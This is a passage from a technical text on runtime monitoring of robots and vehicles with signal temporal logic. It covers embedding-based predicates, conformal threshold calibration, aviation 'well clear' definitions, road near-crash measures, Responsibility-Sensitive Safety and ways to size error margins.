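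### Distance between embeddings

Training a classifier for every concept takes labels and time. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let the designer define a concept with reference images instead. A pretrained encoder turns each reference image and each new camera frame into a vector, called an embedding. A frame satisfies the predicate if its embedding is close enough to the embedding of one of the reference images.

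A predicate in Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) consists of a set of target embeddings, a distance function, a rule for combining the distances to several targets, a comparison sign and a threshold. Usually, δ is the distance from the frame's embedding to the nearest target, and the predicate holds if δ is at most the threshold c, so its robustness is c − δ. If the predicate requires the frame to be far from the targets, the robustness is δ − c. The Boolean and temporal operators use the same minimum and maximum rules as STL, over a finite window of frames.

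One example requires that a gripper is never seen holding an object. The reference images show the object not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409.

| Frame | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest target | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Robustness | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.019 |

(The last robustness value differs from 0.409 − 0.427 by 0.001, presumably because of rounding.) "Always" takes the minimum robustness value, −0.019, so the run violates the requirement. The image at frame 15 does show the object in the gripper.

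If δ is an ordinary straight-line distance, these numbers are real margins in the embedding space, because moving a frame's embedding by less than the size of its robustness can't change the predicate's truth value. But a small change in lighting or camera angle might move the embedding by 0.02, about 5% of the threshold. With an error bound of 0.02, the robustness interval would run from about −0.039 to 0.001, which includes zero, so the verdict would be undecided. Whether 0.02 is a large disturbance depends on the encoder, and the example doesn't include a measured error bound.

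### Two ways to choose the embedding threshold

The threshold sets how similar a frame must be to the reference images. Kapoor and colleagues choose it using recorded runs in which every frame has a ground-truth label. Their first method tries each observed distance as the threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the predicate finds.

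Their other method uses conformal prediction to limit missed cases. For each calibration run, it takes the largest distance among the frames where the concept is truly present, since any smaller threshold would miss at least one such frame. It then applies the conformal rank rule described earlier to these distances, so with 40 calibration runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 37th smallest of the 40 distances.

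The recall theorem states that if the calibration runs and a new run are exchangeable, the predicate finds every true frame in the new run with probability at least 1 − α. This follows from the usual conformal argument, because the predicate finds every true frame exactly when the largest distance among the new run's true frames is no greater than the threshold. The guarantee doesn't limit false positives, since a threshold large enough for every frame to satisfy the predicate would also give perfect recall.

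Both thresholds were tested first on a simulated car with 100 recorded runs, then on a simulated arm that picks up and puts down an object.

| Concept | Precision, best F1 | Recall, best F1 | Precision, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at its goal ("reach") | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Car near the obstacle ("avoid") | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Object grasped | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.883 |
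| Object placed | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.916 |

With the best-F1 thresholds, the car's predicates agreed with the true labels on 98.6% of frames for "reach" and 96.5% for "avoid". Both concepts are rare, which makes high agreement easy to achieve. The precision and recall imply that the car was at its goal in only about 5% of frames, so a "reach" predicate that was always false would have agreed on about 95%. The monitor also checked whether the car visited two goals in the right order, and was correct in every run.

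### When higher recall is less safe

Kapoor and colleagues call the conformal threshold the safety-oriented choice because it reduces missed detections. Whether fewer missed detections make a verdict of "satisfied" safer depends on the predicate's polarity.

For "eventually reach the goal", a false arrival is worse than a missed one, because it makes an unfinished task look complete, while a miss only delays the verdict. The conformal threshold made the monitor more permissive about arrivals, increasing the share of arrival claims that were false from 13% to 21%.

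For "always avoid the obstacle", the negation reverses which mistake is dangerous. The dangerous mistake is now to miss a frame in which the car is near the obstacle, and the recall theorem limits such misses. But in the experiment, the conformal threshold slightly lowered recall, from 0.94 to 0.92. It also slightly lowered recall for both concepts on the robot arm. The method limits how often a run may contain a miss, and if the best-F1 threshold already misses fewer frames than that limit allows, the conformal threshold can be stricter and miss more.

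The recall of 0.883 for grasping doesn't contradict the theorem's 90% guarantee, though it looks low because runs without any misses have a recall of 1. The recall figure pools frames from runs of different lengths, and the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets.

A designer who wants to limit false arrivals can reverse the method. For each of the n calibration runs, the designer finds the smallest distance among the frames where the robot is not at its goal. The threshold is the kth smallest of these distances, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, and the predicate accepts an arrival only if the distance is strictly below it. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the fourth smallest distance. If the runs are exchangeable, a new run then has no false arrivals with probability at least 0.9. This threshold will probably cause many missed arrivals, because the frames just before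 the robot reaches its goal look much like those just after.

### Results on manipulation tasks

Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL, on three simulated manipulation tasks, with two methods that flag camera frames that look unlike those from successful runs. ETL with the best-F1 threshold had the highest average F1 score, 0.817, while the other two methods averaged 0.790 and 0.751. With the conformal threshold, ETL averaged 0.789. Performance varied much more between tasks than between methods. ETL scored 0.961 for picking and placing an object and 0.897 for stacking blocks, but only 0.593 for sorting them by colour.

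On five multi-phase episodes of real robot recordings from the DROID dataset, ETL had a mean F1 score of 0.813 and got the order of the phases right in four. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, had a mean of 0.390 and got the order right in two, though it did slightly better than ETL on the one episode with a chain of four actions. The comparison covered only five episodes and one small model, so it doesn't show how ETL would compare with current vision-language models.

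In a further test on DROID, the temporal formula appeared to work even though one of its predicates failed. The formula required the gripper to hold an object and later release it, and ETL gave the right verdict on this order in all 15 test episodes. But the "release" predicate had a precision of only 0.162, a recall of 1 and 16.3% agreement with the true labels, which implies that it was true in almost every frame. The formula was therefore satisfied almost automatically once the gripper had held something. The open gripper looks much the same before the grasp and after the release, so the encoder gives both moments similar embeddings.

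### From a latent margin to metres

To convert an embedding distance into metres, the designer needs to know how fast the embedding changes as the robot moves. Let d be the physical distance between the robot and the place shown in a reference image, and let δ be the distance between the two embeddings. Suppose that each metre changes the embedding by at least κ and at most K, and that irrelevant changes, such as lighting or a moved box, alter δ by at most ν. Then

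κd − ν ≤ δ ≤ Kd + ν,

and solving for d gives

(δ − ν)/K ≤ d ≤ (δ + ν)/κ.

For example, if δ = 0.3, κ = 0.5 per metre, K = 2 per metre and ν = 0.1, the robot is between 0.1 and 0.8 m from the pictured place. The designer needs the lower limit, which depends on K, to show that the robot has stayed away from an obstacle, and the upper limit, which depends on κ, to show that it has reached its goal.

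A classifier's score needs a similar conversion. Suppose the score changes by at most S per unit of latent distance and the latent state moves by at most K per metre, with everything else in the scene unchanged. The score then changes by at most SK per metre. If no failed state scores above b, a state with score m is at least

(m − b)/(SK)

metres from failure. With S = 0.1, K = 5 and b = 0, a score of 0.2 guarantees 0.4 m. If some failures score as high as 0.15, it guarantees only 0.1 m. A gradient penalty doesn't supply S, because it pushes the slope towards a target on sampled points without enforcing a maximum everywhere.

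These constants are hard to establish for a large vision network. The steepest change found in a set of recorded images is only a lower limit on K, because images outside the set could produce a steeper one. A more practical method is to record the score alongside distances from a laser scanner, fit a curve that converts score to distance, and measure the remaining error on new runs. This gives the designer an error bound in metres, but it also turns the score into a regressed distance and requires the same measurements as training a network to predict distance directly.

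### When no small error bound exists

Converting the score, smoothing it or moving the threshold can't recover information that the latent state lacks. If two places 5 m apart produce the same embedding, κ is 0 at best and the upper limit on d is infinite.

The half-hidden person's true predicate value is either −0.1 or 0.5. The best single output is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by 0.3 in both cases. Subtracting that error gives −0.1, the lower of the two true values. A robot with a valid margin therefore has to act as if the worst case were true, and here it would not accept the run even if the person were 1.0 m away.

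Kim and colleagues offer a way to detect missing information before choosing a margin. In the wax experiment, they estimated the fraction by which the encoded image reduces uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot. The fraction was 0.221 for colour images, 0.801 for infrared and 0.853 for both together. The estimate is a lower limit that depends on a linear classifier, so a low value could also mean that the information is present in a form the classifier can't use.

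Sometimes the missing information is in earlier frames. A single image may show that the gripper is open, but not that it was holding something before. The designer can give the predicate several frames as input, or use a predicate that only has to recognise an open gripper and express the history with temporal operators. If no frame contains the information, as with the temperature of the wax, the robot needs another sensor.

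A probabilistic error bound can hide such a gap. If half-hidden people appear in only 2% of the calibration runs, a bound that holds for 95% of runs can be small because it doesn't have to hold for those runs.

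## Setting a threshold for a vague notion such as near-collision

The warehouse rule requires at least 0.5 m of clearance. The calculations so far have taken that figure as given, but somebody has to choose it. The instruction "don't get too close to people" doesn't specify a distance, and a better sensor won't determine what it should be. If a laser scanner measures the clearance as 0.6 m, two supervisors can agree on the measurement and still disagree about whether the robot was too close.

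The threshold is the distance below which something counts as "too close", and the safety margin is extra distance to allow for possible errors in the readings. Both are in metres, and a designer compares each reading with their sum. If a manual gives only that sum, readers can't tell how much of it is margin.

### What moving the threshold does

If the predicate function is h = d − c, raising the threshold c lowers every predicate value, and therefore their minimum, by the same amount. With c = 0.5 m, the lowest clearance value in the warehouse run is 0.2. With c = 0.8 m it is −0.1, so the same run now breaks the rule. The whole formula also scores −0.1, because it takes the lower of the clearance score and the dock score, which is still 0.25. Lowering c to 0.3 m raises the clearance score to 0.4, but the formula only reaches 0.25, because the dock score is then the lower one.

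Suppose the readings are accurate to within 0.15 m. The designer then accepts a run only if the lowest reading is at least 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 m. If the manual gives only the 0.65 m figure, an engineer who later installs a camera accurate to within 0.05 m can't tell whether the robot may now go as close as 0.55 m. A monitor with a threshold of 0.65 m would also record a violation at a reading of 0.6 m, which is too close to 0.5 m to show whether the robot kept its distance.

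For an upper limit, such as the docking distance, the designer subtracts the margin from the threshold instead.

### "Well clear" in aviation

US aviation law contains a vague distance rule. A pilot who has to give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". Hardy, Jack and Hoffler note in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations* that, with a pilot on board, the meaning of "well clear" depends on the pilot's ability, judgement and preferences. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board, so its detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft and guides the remote pilot around them, needs a numerical definition.

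The protected volume had to be large enough that the other aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, would not order an evasive manoeuvre, and small enough not to interfere with air traffic control. *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* (Johnson, Mueller and Santiago, 2015) studied three candidates. The US standards body RTCA included the values of one of them in DO-365, its 2017 standard for detect-and-avoid systems. The table compares these values with the definition of a near mid-air collision. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft* (Chen, Gill and colleagues) gives that definition as less than 500 ft of horizontal and 100 ft of vertical separation.

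| Definition | Horizontal (ft) | Vertical (ft) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 6,000 | 475, or within 20 s of the same altitude | 30 |
| Candidate 2 | 4,000 | 700 | 35 |
| Candidate 3, values used in DO-365 | 4,000 | 450 | 35 |
| Near mid-air collision | 500 | 100 | none |

Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, spell out the adopted rule. An unmanned aircraft has lost well clear if three conditions hold at once:

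- The current vertical separation is at most 450 ft.
- The predicted horizontal miss distance, assuming that both aircraft fly straight on at constant speed, is at most 4,000 ft.
- A quantity called modified tau is at most 35 seconds.

Plain tau is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. It fails when two aircraft fly side by side and drift together slowly, because tau is then large even if they are very close, and a sudden turn would leave no time to react. Modified tau removes the problem by treating everything within a distance D as already too late:

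τ_mod = (r² − D²) / (r·w) for r > D, and 0 for r ≤ D,

where r is the horizontal distance, w is the closing speed and D is 4,000 ft. If the aircraft are farther apart than D and not closing, τ_mod is infinite.

Suppose another aircraft is 12,000 ft ahead, 3,000 ft to one side and 200 ft higher, and approaches at 300 ft/s parallel to the line of flight. The predicted miss distance is 3,000 ft. The horizontal distance r is about 12,370 ft and τ_mod is 38.1 seconds, so the aircraft are still well clear. Three seconds later, τ_mod is 34.9 seconds and they are no longer well clear, although they are still about 11,500 ft apart. Two aircraft flying side by side at the same speed, 5,000 ft apart, would remain well clear indefinitely, so a single distance threshold could not reproduce both results.

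In STL, "well clear" is the negation of the three joint conditions, so its robustness is the largest of |vertical separation| − 450, miss distance − 4,000 and τ_mod − 35. At the first moment these are −250, −1,000 and 3.1, so the robustness is 3.1. The first two terms are in feet and the third is in seconds, so the designer would have to rescale them before interpreting the size of the robustness.

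### Choosing the volume by collision risk

The researchers tied the size of the volume to the probability that two aircraft that ignore each other and lose well clear will have a near mid-air collision. A larger volume takes in more harmless encounters, so this probability falls as the volume grows.

The US government's research panel had tuned candidates 1 and 2 to a risk of 1.5%. Candidate 2 sets the vertical limit at 700 ft, but controllers accept 500 ft between aircraft flying by instruments and aircraft flying visually, so an encounter they consider acceptable could count as a loss of well clear. Candidate 3 lowers the limit to 450 ft. *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres, 2019) gives a required risk of below 5% and an achieved risk of 2.2% for the adopted definition. The smaller volume may explain the rise from 1.5%. If vertical separations were spread evenly and every near-collision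 stayed inside the volume, lowering the limit from 700 to 450 ft would raise the risk to 1.5% × 700/450, or about 2.3%.

More than one definition can meet the same risk target. Many aircraft without transponders also lack TCAS, so the main reason for such a large volume doesn't apply when an unmanned aircraft meets one of them. NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) lists four smaller candidate volumes for these encounters, all with a vertical limit of 450 ft. The last column shows the distance at which the unmanned aircraft must start to turn to stay well clear.

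| Miss distance (ft) | Modified tau (s) | Risk of near-collision after a loss | Turn begins at (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 | 5% | 1.8 |
| 2,200 | 0 | 5% | 1.9 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 6.9% | 1.6 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 3.7% | 2.3 |

A longer time threshold can make up for a shorter distance, so the candidates with 2,000 and 2,200 ft carry the same risk, and the choice between them had to rest on other grounds. The RTCA committee chose 2,200 ft, whose time threshold of zero reduces the definition to a cylinder around the aircraft. This candidate also did better in Chen and colleagues' simulations on the timing and number of alerts.

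Those simulations raise doubts about how much the exact threshold matters for safety. Across a million encounters with perfect surveillance, a detect-and-avoid system prevented about 97 to 98% of near-collisions under every definition, including the much larger one from DO-365. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the definitions. With a sensor range of only 2 nautical miles, however, Serres reports that near-collisions rose sharply under the two largest definitions. In head-on simulations by Hardy and colleagues, an aircraft using the DO-365 definition had to begin its turn at least 3.4 nautical miles away, well beyond that sensor's range. A threshold that seems more cautious can therefore be less safe if the aircraft's sensor can't detect others early enough to maintain that separation.

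The probability criterion makes the choice explicit and testable, but someone still has to decide that 5% is acceptable, and the percentage depends on the traffic in the simulation. For small drones, AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reports a different recommendation of 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues also derive a separate near-collision volume for smaller aircraft in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Risk-Based Approach* describes a proposal to replace "well clear" in the regulation with "adequate separation", so that the required distance can vary with the acceptable risk in each situation.

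The aviation standards keep the threshold separate from the margin. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the alerting system multiplied the miss-distance threshold by 1.52 to guard against turns by the other aircraft and errors in tracking it. This raises the DO-365 threshold from 4,000 ft to about 6,080 ft, or one nautical mile. Thipphavong and colleagues, modelling what such a system might do, added only 0.09 nautical miles, or about 550 ft. Both studies used the same definition of "well clear" but made different allowances for error, which readers could not have seen from a single published figure of 6,080 ft.

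### Near-crashes on the road

Road safety researchers need to count near-collisions because crashes are rare. A common measure is time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Another is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the place where two paths cross and the other arriving there. The US Federal Highway Administration's software for finding conflicts in simulated traffic uses default cut-offs of 1.5 seconds for time-to-collision and 5 seconds for post-encroachment time.

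These measures can disagree about a single encounter. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 18 m from a lorry that blocks the road ahead. The time-to-collision is 1.2 seconds, which is below the 1.5-second threshold. The driver brakes at a little over 6.25 m/s², stops just short, waits for the lorry to move off and reaches the crossing point 6 seconds after the lorry has left it. The post-encroachment time is above the 5-second threshold, so that measure does not count the encounter as a near-collision. The results differ because time-to-collision reflects how soon the crash would have come if the driver had not reacted, while post-encroachment time reflects how closely the vehicles actually followed each other through the same spot.

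Conversely, if a cyclist clears a junction 0.8 seconds before a car passes through at constant speed, the two have a very short post-encroachment time of 0.8 seconds, but there is no time-to-collision to compute because they were never on a collision course.

Naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary drivers for months with cameras in their own cars, often use neither number. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study in the United States defined a near-crash as a situation that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash, where "rapid" means braking, steering or accelerating close to the limits of the vehicle. The case of the driver who braked for the lorry would probably qualify, and that of the cyclist and the car would not. This definition relies on the driver's reaction to identify danger, which works well for reviewing video afterwards. It is a poor specification for a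 robot because the robot's own conduct affects whether an event counts. A robot that never brakes hard would record few near-crashes, even if it should have braked hard in many situations.

Time-to-collision needs some care as an STL predicate. With a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s it is 5 seconds, but if the closing speed could be wrong by 1 m/s, the true value could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10 seconds. As the closing speed approaches zero, time-to-collision has no upper limit, so no fixed error bound in seconds can hold. Multiplying out the division avoids this. "Time-to-collision is at least 1.5 seconds" has the same truth value as

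gap − 1.5 × closing speed ≥ 0,

which here equals 7 m. An error of 1 m/s in the closing speed now changes the value by 1.5 m, whatever the speed. The threshold is the same 1.5 seconds, but the designer can now state a finite margin.

### A safe distance derived from braking

The traffic rule that Lin and colleagues use as an example asks a car to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the car ahead stops unexpectedly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, turns that idea into a formula. Let v be the speed of the following car and u the speed of the car ahead. The following car may accelerate at up to a during its response time T, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than B. The minimum safe gap is

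vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the following car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, T is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the actual gap is 30 m, the following car is 26.5 m too close. A time-to-collision threshold would not flag this encounter, because the cars aren't closing. RSS seems the better guide here, since the danger is that the car ahead might brake hard.

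The formula still depends on judgement. If the designer assumes that the following car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum gap drops to 36.3 m, so twenty metres of "safe distance" depend on one assumption about brakes and road surface. The designer now has to decide what braking a driver can reasonably count on, which is easier to investigate than the original vague question because braking can be measured.

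RSS doesn't require a car to keep the safe gap at all times, since another driver may cut in. It requires a proper response once the gap becomes too short. Hekmatnejad and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*, translated these rules into STL. Write S for "the gap is safe" and X for "at the next step". In simplified form, the rule for the following car is

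G((S ∧ X¬S) → X(S R[0,T) (acceleration ≤ a) ∧ S R[T,∞) (acceleration ≤ −b))).

The operator R, "release", requires the condition on its right to hold throughout the interval unless the condition on its left has already become true. In words, whenever the gap goes from safe to unsafe, the car must limit its acceleration for T seconds and then brake until the gap is safe again.

A margin is harder to apply to this formula than to a plain distance rule. S appears with both polarities, so the designer needs an error bound in both directions. The rule also depends on detecting the exact moment when S becomes false. If the gap shrinks gradually, S might go from 0.3 m to −0.2 m in one step, giving the trigger a robustness of 0.2 and its negation −0.2. The robustness of "if p then q" is the larger of the values for "not p" and q, so this event can never bring the formula's robustness below −0.2,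 even if the car doesn't brake. An error bound of 0.25 m would leave the verdict undecided. When another car cuts in and S jumps from 20 m to −15 m, the same failure to brake can produce a large negative score. A designer who wants gradual cases to register could instead require braking whenever the gap has stayed unsafe for the whole response time, because the trigger's robustness then increases as the gap shrinks.

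### When the labellers disagree

The designer could ask warehouse staff how close a robot can come before they find it too close, since no braking formula covers this. For example, ten people could watch recordings of the robot passing someone, and a laser scanner would already have measured the clearance in each.

| Clearance (m) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
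| People who say "too close" | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A threshold that follows the majority label lies between 0.5 and 0.6 m. Even with perfect distance measurements, a monitor using it would match only 50 of the 60 individual labels, or 83%. More training could not raise that figure for a monitor whose only input is distance. If the designer counts the other 17% as network errors and adds a margin for them, that margin will reflect disagreement among the labelers.

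Some of the disagreement may still come from people misjudging distances on video. The designer can test this by showing the measured clearance on the screen and asking again. If the answers converge, the labellers shared a standard but misjudged the distance; otherwise, they have different standards. Seven votes out of ten could come from ten people who are all unsure, or from seven who always object at 0.5 m and three who never do, and asking each person twice helps distinguish these cases. In the second case, the designer should find out who the seven are, because people who work beside the robot may have a better claim to set the threshold than people who only watch the recordings.

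Training a network on majority votes discards this disagreement, since votes of 7–3 and 10–0 give the same label. Training it on the share of votes preserves the disagreement, but the output is then a proportion of people, which gives no margin in metres. It seems better to have the network estimate only distance and let the designer apply the staff's thresholds afterwards.

The designer could also use two cut-offs. Below 0.4 m the robot is clearly too close, at 0.8 m or more it is clearly not, and anything between is borderline. The warehouse run's lowest reading of 0.7 m scores 0.3 against the lower cut-off and −0.1 against the upper one, so the run is borderline. A borderline verdict differs from an undecided one, which better sensors can resolve, because a clearance of exactly 0.6 m is borderline however accurately it is measured.

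Interval STL can represent both camera error and a vague threshold, since Baird and colleagues also allow the threshold to be uncertain. With a threshold anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 m, the clearance robustness lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. A reading error of up to 0.15 m widens this to [−0.25, 0.45]. But the wider interval doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the meaning of "too close" and how much from the camera, so the designer should compute and report the two separately.

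### Fitting thresholds to recorded behaviour

A designer with recordings of good behaviour can try to infer the threshold from them. Parametric STL, which Asarin, Donzé, Maler and Ničković introduced in 2011, allows symbols in place of the constants in a formula. The task is then to find the values for which a recorded run satisfies the formula. The warehouse run satisfies G[0,5](d ≥ c) for any c up to 0.7 m. This limit is the old threshold of 0.5 m plus the old robustness of 0.2 m, because raising the threshold lowers the robustness by the same amount.

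With two unknowns there is usually no single tightest answer. Suppose the designer leaves both the deadline and the docking distance open, F[0,s](g ≤ q). The smallest q that the run satisfies depends on s:

| Deadline s (s) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest docking distance q (m) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Each pair (q, s) on the boundary fits the run equally tightly, so the recording doesn't determine whether "docked promptly" should mean within 0.4 m by second 4 or within 0.05 m by second 5. The well-clear studies could likewise trade distance for time at a fixed risk. Loosening q or s never makes a satisfied formula fail, so a program can trace the boundary by repeated halving instead of testing every combination.

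In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) use successful robot runs to set thresholds for words such as "near". A vision-language model takes a video of a human or animal performing a task and writes formulas such as "the hand is eventually near the object, and soon afterwards engages it", but it is not allowed to supply any numbers. The researchers calculate the thresholds from 70% of the robot runs. If a quantity must stay below a limit, they set the limit at a high quantile of its values, such as the 95th percentile, and if it must stay above one, at a low quantile. They then check each formula on the other 30% of the runs and keep it only if the 10th percentile of its robustness is at least 0, so that about nine in ten of those runs satisfy it. All seven formulas for a cube-pushing task passed.

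The held-out check matters because an "always" formula is satisfied only if the limit holds at every step. A limit that covers 95% of single readings may still fail at least once in most runs. Setting the limit at a quantile of the runs' worst values would avoid this problem.

In simulation, robots trained with the fitted formulas succeeded at some point in 85.8% of episodes across four manipulation tasks, compared with 81.5% for hand-written rewards. But on one task, where the robot had to stand a peg upright and let go, the peg was upright at some point in 59% of episodes and still upright at the end in only 5%. Atasever and colleagues traced this to the fitted tolerance for "upright", which allowed a tilt of 15.9° even though the peg tips over beyond 11.8°. The tolerance was probably too loose because the benchmark counts a peg as upright even while the gripper holds it, so successful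 examples needn't show what happens when the robot releases a leaning peg.

In this case there was a sharp physical limit, but the data did not reveal it. Successful runs show where a robot has been, and the boundary of failure may lie well inside or outside that region. If the warehouse robots had never come within 1.5 m of anyone, fitting to their records would set "too close" at about 1.5 m, even if people were comfortable at 1 m. Finding the boundary requires data from some failures, or at least from runs that came close to failing.

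### Changing the constraint at run time

All these methods fix the threshold before the robot starts work. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the constraint while a robot arm is in use, by supplying an image of a situation to avoid. The safety filter takes the image's encoding as an extra input and treats a latent state as unsafe if its similarity to that encoding exceeds a threshold set by conformal calibration. During training, any image from the world model's dataset can serve as the constraint, so the user can set a new one without retraining the filter.

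Defining a predicate with an image suits requirements that depend on the day's work, but it makes the error bound harder to reuse. If a predicate returns a distance in metres, moving its threshold leaves the grounding error unchanged. But a new image defines a new predicate, so a bound measured for "the arm is near the mug" is not guaranteed to hold for "the arm is near the edge of the table", where the encoder may be much less reliable.

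### One cut-off or a band

The main argument for a single sharp cut-off is that people have to test and compare systems. Johnson and colleagues point out that one can't calculate how much a detect-and-avoid system reduces losses of separation until someone has defined separation numerically. Hardy and colleagues likewise value a repeatable target. A sharp rule also prevents an operator from deciding after an incident that 0.45 m wasn't too close. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary at the edge, since a vertical separation of 451 ft between aircraft is hardly safer than one of 449 ft, but speed limits work despite being arbitrary in the same way.

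A band is more useful than a single cut-off for deciding what to do. The alerting software in Chen and colleagues' study issues a preventive alert, mainly a warning not to climb or descend, when the vertical separation is between 450 and 700 ft. It issues stronger alerts when it predicts a loss of well clear. A band also stops a robot from repeatedly changing speed. With a single cut-off at 0.5 m, a robot whose clearance wavers between 0.49 and 0.51 m would keep slowing down and speeding up. It moves steadily if it slows below 0.5 m and speeds up again only above 0.8 m.

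Defining a near-collision by a band, though, means justifying two edges, each as sharp as a single cut-off, and someone still has to decide whether a borderline run passes. The warehouse designer can reasonably judge every run against 0.5 m, so that results from different months remain comparable, and have the robot slow down whenever the clearance falls below 0.8 m. On the readings in the table, the robot would slow down at second 3 and the run would still pass.

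## Choosing the size of the margin

The acceptance rule requires a value for the error bound ε, and the warehouse examples used an assumed value. A designer can derive ε from limits on how fast each function can change, measure it on recorded runs, or compute it from a probability model of the error. These methods require different information and can produce very different margins for the same robot.

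### Worst-case bounds from Lipschitz constants

If a designer knows a Lipschitz constant for every step between the latent state and the predicate value, multiplying these constants limits how much any error in the latent state can change the predicate value. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) uses this reasoning in a planner that a designer can adapt to new obstacles without retraining it.

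The planner is a generative model trained on demonstrations of several ways to reach a goal, such as passing above or below an obstacle. A latent vector z with two or four coordinates selects which way to take. Unlike a world model's latent state, z describes a plan rather than the robot's situation. A decoder turns z into a path of waypoints, and a barrier function b gives each waypoint a value that is at least 0 if the waypoint is safe. The robustness of "b is always at least 0" is the lowest value of b on the path.

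Let L_τ be the maximum change in the path per unit change in z, and L_b the maximum change in b per unit of distance. If z changes by r, every barrier value changes by at most L_b·L_τ·r, and so does their minimum. With L_b = 1, L_τ = 4 and r = 0.05, the robustness changes by at most 0.2.

The straight line between two safe waypoints can cut the corner of an obstacle. If neighbouring waypoints are at most ℓ apart, a margin of L_b·ℓ/2 at each waypoint makes the whole path safe, for the same reason that an allowance of LΔ/2 covers the time between two samples.

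Zhang and colleagues use a margin of 0.05 in all their experiments. If b is an ordinary distance, so that L_b = 1, this margin is enough for waypoints up to 0.1 apart. But in one task the path goes from (0, 0) to (10, 0) in 50 steps, so the average step is at least 0.2 and the margin would have to be at least 0.1. Their finding that all the final paths in this task were safe doesn't depend on the margin, because they tested every line segment against the obstacles.

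### Where the constants come from

Zhang and colleagues assume that the Lipschitz constants exist within a limited range of latent values, but they do not prove this or report values for the constants. They acknowledge that their training method encourages this property without guaranteeing it. They report that the median slope of the safety margin during the search was between 0.09 and 0.46 per unit of latent distance in the three tasks. A worst-case bound depends on the steepest slope, and the median gives little information about that.

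The experiments also suggest that the constant for the decoder contributed little to safety. The method first moves z towards safer plans, then adjusts any waypoints that are still unsafe, working directly from the known shapes of the obstacles. In the tests with the third set of obstacles, moving z alone produced safe paths in only 10 to 20% of episodes, and adding the waypoint adjustment raised this to 100%.

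A designer can bound a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers, but the product is often too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can double the distance between two inputs, the bound is 1,024, so a latent error of 0.01 could change the output by more than 10. Measuring slopes at sampled points gives a smaller estimate, but the network may be steeper elsewhere.

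A learned predicate needs measurements in any case, because a Lipschitz constant limits how fast ĥ changes and not how far it is from h. Suppose a laser scanner shows that the clearance reading is within 0.05 m of the truth at a set of tested robot positions, and every other position is within 0.02 m of a tested one. Moving the robot by a metre changes the true clearance by at most 1 m, and suppose it changes the reading by at most 3 m. The error between tested positions is then at most

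0.05 + (3 + 1) × 0.02 = 0.13 m.

This bound holds at every position, whichever path the robot takes. But covering a 10 m by 10 m floor this densely requires testing at least about 80,000 positions, and the result applies only to one arrangement of people, racks and lights.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Calibration on recorded runs needs no Lipschitz constants, but the designer has to treat each run, rather than each reading, as one case. Suppose the designer records 100 warehouse runs with twelve readings each, pools the 1,200 errors and sets ε at their 95th percentile. Sixty errors are then larger than ε. They could all come from five runs or from sixty different ones, so the share of runs with an error above ε could be anywhere between 5% and 60%. This share matters because a single overestimate at the wrong moment can hide a violation of an "always" formula.

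To avoid this problem, the designer gives each run one score, its largest dangerous error:

R = the maximum of ĥ − h over all predicates and instants.

For a predicate under an odd number of negations, the dangerous error is h − ĥ. The designer then applies the conformal rank rule to these scores. If the runs are exchangeable, then with probability at least 1 − α no reading in a new run has a dangerous error above ε, so ρ ≥ ρ̂ − ε. With α = 0.05, 19 runs are enough for a finite bound, however many readings each run contains.

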